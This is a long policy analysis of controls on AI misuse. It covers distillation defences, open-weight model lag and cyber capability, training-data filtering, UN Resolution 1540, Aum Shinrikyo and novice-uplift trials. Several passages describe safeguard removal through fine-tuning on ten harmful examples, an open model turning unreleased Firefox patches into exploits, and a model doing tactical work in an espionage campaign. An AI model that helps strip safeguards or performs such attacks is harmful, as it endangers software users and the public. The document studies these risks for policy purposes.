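By October Anthropic had better defences. Distillers most want the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so Anthropic focused on protecting it. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes how the company limits the movement of reasoning data between accounts and uses a two-stage filter to block attempts to extract it. The filter wrongly flags less than 0.1% of requests. Persistent abusers face bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

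Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that these measures cut collected data by 90% to 99%. The company can only count the distillers it recognises, and the small remainder may still be useful. A 99% cut would have left 160,000 of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February. Distillers can also turn to a competitor with weaker defences, as Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards frustrated it. Anthropic therefore wants other developers and cloud companies to take part.

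Stopping distillation completely would probably slow the spread of capabilities but not end it. Several Chinese companies deny relying on the method. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story". He attributes many of the model's gains to its size, 2.8 trillion parameters.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

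In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach the score of the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it had done so 93 days before his estimate. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since, so any such estimate depends partly on its date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

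Other measures of general ability give similar results. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged the gap on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks models can complete.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. They used an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw.

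AISI ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, the previous version. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and had them attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks, but on the long attack it matched only a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks.

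| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and a long simulated attack | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | About fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

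The longer lag in cybersecurity may be partly due to a single closed model. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The gap had been closing over a longer period, since AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025.

The gap may now widen again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that limits on chip rental and distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. Raschka's figure is too early to test this estimate, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the new chip rule took effect and only weeks after Anthropic described its new defences.

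### What a few months are worth

Restricting access to a closed model mostly delays attackers, and the delay is valuable only if defenders use it. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider comparable, arrived about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had argued in June that nobody could keep such abilities from attackers any longer. He was right about the trend, but defenders still had about two more months before GLM-5.3's weights were released.

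Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders have a 150-day lead over attackers. If they need 60 days to find the flaws, 30 to fix them and 90 to get the fixes installed, attackers will have 30 days to exploit the flaws. Halving the installation time would leave defenders 15 days to spare.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. The code for Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. A software maker that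 has found hundreds of flaws with a restricted model therefore has to ship its fixes quickly.

Defenders seem to be using the time to fix vulnerabilities. After a run of critical disclosures in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, guessed that work behind the scenes had sped up as more people joined the effort to patch the internet. But he expected the rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off, so the lead may well end before the repairs are finished.

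### What still works after release

A developer can make a published model less dangerous by removing harmful material from its training data. Anyone who can retrain a model can easily undo its refusals, but it is harder to bring out knowledge the model never had. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without text related to biological threats, then tried to add the knowledge by retraining them on such text. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps of retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

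The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them in a prompt, so a misuser with the right papers or a search tool could supply what the filtering had removed. An Anthropic experiment in the same year had a more modest result, removing about a third of a model's above-chance performance on questions about weapons of mass destruction. Both experiments used models far smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model may be able to work out missing facts from what remains. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can't understand software flaws can't help programmers fix them. It also depends on the developer's willingness, because nobody can filter the training data once the model has been trained.

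Hardware limits who can run the largest models. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and open-weight models that fit on a single server or chip lag further behind than the estimates above suggest. But GLM-5.3 has only 320 billion parameters, so a compressed copy fits easily on one server. Hardware is therefore a weak limit on hacking, where a misuser may need little besides the model. The limit also weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models from a year or less earlier.

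Many people who use open-weight models never download them, because another company runs the model and sells access. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used in August were open-weight. The companies that run these models can read requests, add filters and check customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. A careful misuser can choose a company that skips these checks, or rent chips and run the model themselves, so the checks would mostly stop people without the skill or patience to avoid them. Sites that store the model files can also remove a dangerous model, but copies survive, as they did after Civitai's ban.

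Controls on physical materials, such as DNA screening, work as well after a model's weights are released as before, but they do nothing to stop someone from using that model to break into a network.

### Does restricting open models make things worse?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models can reduce safety by pushing people towards channels that nobody monitors. If a government blocks legitimate access to a capable model without offering an alternative, he expects users to turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips and private copies. Officials would then know less about who is using AI and for what. He points to the smuggling of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their employer had banned.

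Gomes also thinks that restriction addresses the wrong weakness. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by retraining it through the company's own service, using ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Closed weights did not prevent this. Restriction would also harm some countries much more than others. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, 30 of them with AI chips, so for many governments an open-weight model is one of the few ways to run capable AI without depending on a foreign company.

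His evidence that people get round restrictions is stronger than his evidence that safety suffers as a result. Chip smugglers were evading export controls, and the employees were mostly using ordinary public services, so neither example shows misusers becoming more dangerous because a developer kept its weights private. A misuser who turns to an unmonitored model usually gets a weaker one. The retraining experiment exposed a real weakness, but a company that offers retraining can inspect the examples, test the result and close the account. AISI points out that the company can do none of these things once it has published the weights.

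AISI also accepts much of the case for openness. Organisations can run open models without sending data to anyone, no provider can withdraw them, and some safety research needs the weights. Hugging Face had to fall back on an open Chinese model when it was under attack, so it has practical reasons to agree. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

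Gomes proposes building the controls into the chips. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body, and models above a higher threshold would run only on approved hardware. This might preserve some control over a model that anyone can copy. But older chips would keep working for years without these features, and the scheme depends on the cooperation of a few companies, chiefly Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. The approved-hardware rule would also stop people from freely copying and running the most capable models, so Gomes in effect accepts restricting open weights at the frontier.

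For now, American policy places few restrictions on open models. Mozilla, which campaigns for them, says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models.

Gomes' argument is most persuasive when a comparable open-weight model is already available, because withholding another one then deprives honest users of a useful model and barely hinders misusers. It is much weaker for the first open-weight model with a dangerous new ability. Withholding that model keeps the ability out of general circulation until competing developers catch up, which at the current pace will probably take only months.

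## How do controls built by states reach people who act for none?

States control people who act for no state mainly by passing domestic laws and making companies apply them, so the controls are only as strong as the law in the country where a misuser works. Other countries can pressure a government that breaks an arms treaty by asking to inspect its sites, cutting off its trade or threatening its cities, but they can't put comparable pressure on six people in a rented house. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every state to control what private people do with weapons of mass destruction, and some writers now want a similar rule for AI.

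### Why the treaties were not enough

Diplomats wrote the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to stop states from acquiring them. As Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, only the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out in any detail its members' duty to make it a crime for individuals to acquire or use the weapons. The attacks of September 2001 made governments worry that terrorists might buy such weapons. Then governments learned that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, was running a private network that sold nuclear technology to states, so they had to worry about private sellers too.

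Because amending the treaties could have taken years, the United States went to the Security Council, whose 15 members can bind every UN member when they find a threat to international peace. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously after seven months of negotiation. Many governments agreed with its aim but disliked the method, because the Council had usually ordered measures against a particular threat and was now legislating for everyone. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* quotes India's objection: "who will monitor the monitors?" Ahlström finds nothing in the UN Charter that clearly forbids such a resolution, and suggests that the best sign of states' acceptance is whether they carry it out.

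### What every state must do

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Motive doesn't matter, so the definition covers a smuggler who wants money as well as a terrorist. The resolution places three main duties on states:

- They must not support non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.
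- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, move or use these weapons, and that also cover attempts, accomplices and anyone who helps or pays.
- They must keep account of related materials and guard them, police their borders, control exports and the financing and transport of exports, check end users, and punish violations.

These duties correspond to four of the five kinds of control on AI misuse, all except professional codes. But the resolution calls for "appropriate effective" measures without defining them or listing the items to control, so each state largely judges its own work. The resolution sets no penalty for a state that does nothing, and the committee's experts have no mandate to approach a government uninvited or to tell it which risks to tackle first.

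Companies do much of the checking. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, describes a meeting in March 2026 with the delivery company DHL, which screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists. DHL works in more than 220 countries and territories, so its checks may reach places with weak customs services, although they miss first-time buyers, as other list checks do.

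### How far states have carried it out

By August 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had filed a first report on what they had done, and states had filed 539 reports in all, according to a United Nations briefing. A UN record of that briefing also lists 48 states that had drawn up action plans and 24 that had made 33 requests for help between them. By March 2026, 157 states had named an official contact, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

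These figures mostly count reports filed, and a state can file a report that describes hardly any controls. Ahlström found that some governments had cited their export laws as if those also satisfied the duty to ban private weapons-making. His breakdown from April 2006, when 129 states had reported, is more revealing.

| Control | States that reported having it, April 2006 |
| --- | --- |
| Export controls covering weapons-related items | 80 |
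| Penalties for breaking export law | 69 |
| End-use controls | 49 |
| Controls on intangible transfers | 38 |
| Controls on financial services for such exports | 16 |
| Controls on transport services for such exports | 9 |

Twenty years ago, fewer than a third of the reporting states controlled intangible transfers, which matter most for AI. The share has surely risen since then, but progress has been uneven. UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export control laws, in a region that has become a major destination for AI chips.

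The UN committee that oversees the resolution is also short of people. In March 2026 it had no chair, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled. The United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide for states, but the committee published its first one, on export controls, only in the past year or so. A full review of how states have carried out the resolution is due by December 2027.

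### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what a private group could do when several of these controls were missing. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Much of the detail comes from interviews with cult members, some of them on death row, for the study that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues updated in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012).

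Aum's biological programme failed completely. In 1990 the cult sprayed large volumes of what it hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks, near targets that included Japan's parliament and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. The cult turned to anthrax in 1992 and again apparently harmed no one. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and that the attacks would probably have failed anyway because its production and spraying methods were crude. The programme's head had studied veterinary medicine and virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria.

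Fear of being traced may have contributed to the failure. Aum decided not to order anthrax from a culture collection because investigators might have linked the purchase to the cult. It apparently tried to steal some from a laboratory, failed, and ended up with a vaccine strain from a sympathiser. The collections' records therefore seem to have deterred the cult from using its best source, without anyone there having to refuse an order.

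The cult's chemical programme succeeded. On 20 March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, explained the difference: growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

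Japan had no law against making or possessing sarin until after the subway attack, according to the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. It also had laws, later changed, that kept the police out of religious organisations' affairs. In 1993, neighbours complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around a cult building. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack.

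When the police did act, they had ample powers. The Los Angeles Times (2001) describes 2,500 officers raiding the cult's compounds, where they found enough ingredients for 6.5 tons of sarin. Police arrested members for offences as minor as running red lights and failing to return a library book. Ordinary policing had already interrupted the weapons work once, by accident. In 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

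Resolution 1540 would have required Japan to ban sarin production. With that ban, the police could have acted before anyone died, but the resolution would not have required anyone to test the samples.

### A plot with fewer helpers

Aum needed many people, any of whom might have talked. Its inner circle included a doctor as well as the virologist, and ordinary members staffed its production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for. In an invented example, each of 12 helpers independently has a 5% chance of alerting the authorities. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. If AI replaces ten of them, the chance falls to about 10%.

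The real effect is probably smaller, because helpers do not decide independently, and even a large group can keep a secret if everyone in it is guilty of a crime. About a dozen of Aum's inner circle had personally committed crimes, including killings, and Bleek thinks this made it hard for them to leave.

Someone who recruits fewer people sends fewer messages that the police could intercept and pays fewer wages that a bank could notice. They may also buy less if good advice spares them failed experiments. The AI company may witness the misuse in place of the people who weren't recruited, but only if the misuser relies on a hosted model.

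AI cannot replace the materials themselves. The resolution's duties to guard pathogens and chemicals therefore become more important as helpers become less necessary.

### How much does AI help a novice?

In three trials from 2025 and 2026, AI helped beginners much more with written work than with laboratory work. Each trial had a comparison group with access to the internet but no AI model. For its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organisation Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory and gave them tasks that together resemble the steps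 of making a virus.

| Trial | What the novices did | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Wrote an acquisition plan | Average score 25% | Average score 63% with Claude Opus 4 |
| Computer-based tasks, 2026 | Answered biology problems | Baseline | About four times as accurate |
| Active Site, 2025 | Completed the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% of participants | 5.2% of participants |

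The laboratory result fits what happened to Aum, whose members could read about bacteria but struggled to grow the right ones. But AI may still help with lab work, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Those with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

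The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's. Better models could give better practical advice, though a novice would still have to carry it out by hand. A trial with late-2026 models would be much more informative about the present danger.

For hacking, the public evidence comes mostly from tests of models working alone, such as the attacks on simulated company networks described earlier. Testing models this way makes some sense, because an AI agent can carry out the steps of an attack, not just explain them. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign left most of the tactical work to a model. A novice with a capable agent may therefore need little skill beyond choosing a target and getting past the safeguards.

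### Is the lone attacker the right worry?

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (2026) argue that AI companies have focused too much on a single person making a pandemic virus and neglected terrorist groups, states, chemical weapons and improvised explosives. Each weapon involves different technical steps, so tests on viruses give little evidence of whether a model would help someone make sarin. Hersman and Nelson also warn that someone who uses AI for a chemical attack now may be rehearsing for a biological one.

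Aum's history supports their argument. The group was organised, its chemical weapons killed people and its biological weapons did not. It also moved from a single murder to attempts at mass killing, the kind of escalation they fear. Their evidence about the companies is weaker because it rests largely on what the companies publish, and a company might test for chemical weapons without saying so. They open with Rocco Casagrande, who in 2023 brought officials at the White House complex a box of test tubes holding the ingredients for a deadly pandemic, after a chatbot had given him the recipe. Casagrande is a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, so his example shows little about what a novice could do.

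There is also a case for giving lone attackers special attention, because groups recruit, rent buildings and quarrel, which gives the older controls more chances to catch them. The supplier may be the only one to notice a person working alone with AI, so money spent on AI safeguards could plausibly do the most good against lone attackers. But this is an argument about where to add a layer of control, and safeguards that look only for virologists would miss a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

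Hersman and Nelson want governments and companies to pool what they know. Governments have classified intelligence about dangerous groups, and companies can see suspicious behaviour by users. Joint teams with security clearances could look at both. Such teams might have helped in cases where a warning never left the company, but they would also give intelligence agencies a closer view of what ordinary people ask chatbots.

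### Two ways to write a UN rule

Resolution 1540 doesn't mention AI or software, and Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that it can't be interpreted to cover them. AI is not a "means of delivery", which the resolution limits to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In her view, AI is also not one of the "related materials" that states must control, because governments have always taken that phrase to mean things like toxins and specialised equipment.

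She may be too strict on the second point. The resolution's definition of related materials includes "technology" on national control lists that could help someone design or make the weapons, so a state that listed a model for that reason would have a fair case. UNICRI's *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* shows that the checklist the UN committee uses to review states also has an entry for intangible transfers. And the resolution already requires states to forbid people from making nerve agents, with or without AI. It clearly leaves out harm done without a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, such as an attack on a power grid.

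Nicolini sets out two options.

| | Amend Resolution 1540 | Write a new resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it would do | Add AI and autonomous systems to the definitions; require national laws on AI-enabled weapons and reports on private development that affects security | Define AI-enabled weapons; make states control dual-use software and access to cloud computing for training; set up international oversight of private developers |
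| Advantage | Uses duties and a committee that states already know | Fits the technology and leaves the old resolution intact |
| Drawback | Advanced states may resist, and the original purpose may blur | Needs agreement in the Council and could take years |

Both options need the consent of the United States and China, since either can veto a resolution and each is home to leading AI developers. Amending Resolution 1540 looks quicker, but it would reopen a document whose committee already struggles to agree. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the UK government welcomed this year's agreement on the committee's work programme as something that "cannot be taken for granted". If talks on a new resolution failed, only the AI controls would be at risk.

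Nicolini's main example doesn't fit her argument very well. UN investigators reported that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, may have attacked people in Libya in 2020 without a human choosing the targets. She treats this as an AI weapon reaching a non-state group. But what happened is disputed, and by her own account Turkey was arming Libya's UN-recognised government. Fighters on that side might well count as acting under a state's authority, in which case even an amended resolution would not have covered them.

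For now, the UN is discussing AI more than regulating it. In September 2025, academics and officials met in London to start an initiative on how AI might both threaten the aims of Resolution 1540 and help states achieve them, according to UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched*.

### When a rule about terrorists becomes a rule about rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes relying less on law and more on direct control of the technology. Powerful states would deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage. That threat would do little to deter a terrorist group with no data centre, so states would keep dangerous AI away from such groups by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and getting companies to screen for misuse. The paper also suggests using chips that can report their location, which would help a government notice when a shipment had ended up in the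 wrong place.

The paper argues that even rival states share an interest in stopping terrorists, because a terrorist with a biological weapon endangers all of them. Rival governments have cooperated on such grounds before, as in the unanimous vote for Resolution 1540. But tracking chips well enough to stop smugglers would also reveal each state's computing power to rivals who might sabotage it.

Differing definitions also cause problems. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts "small pariah states" as rogue actors along with terrorists, whereas Resolution 1540 covers only people who act without a state's authority. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Kim worries about a similar shift, that end-user checks could turn the resolution against states. If a licence is refused, the buyer's government may take the refusal as a judgment on itself and conclude that a rule against terrorists is now being used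 against competitors. Some governments already feared this in the debates before the 2004 vote.

Controls meant for non-state actors can easily end up targeting particular countries. The American chip rule of November 2026, for example, sorts companies by where they or their parent companies are based. That rule is not presented as implementing Resolution 1540, but a UN rule on AI would rely on the same licensing offices. States that expected the UN rule to be used against them would have little reason to vote for it or carry it out. Kim asks governments to agree first on how to tell state from non-state actors, which will be especially hard when the buyer is a technology company with a government investor.

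### When the state is the customer

Governments made the first nuclear weapons and kept most of the nuclear material under their own control, but private companies hold the most capable AI models. States therefore depend on these companies to keep the technology from other non-state actors. This works as long as states and companies agree on what counts as misuse.

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

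The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

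Each side has a reasonable fear. An army cannot easily rely on a tool whose maker might restrict it during a war, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how a country defends itself. But supplier checks on criminals depend on the same power to refuse or withdraw a model. If governments punish companies for using that power against officials, companies may hesitate to build it into their contracts and products.

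A UN rule modelled on Resolution 1540 would not settle such a dispute. It would oblige governments to stop private people from misusing AI, but would not restrict a government's own use, however harmful. It might also strengthen the government's position, because a state required to control its AI companies has another reason to insist that they obey.
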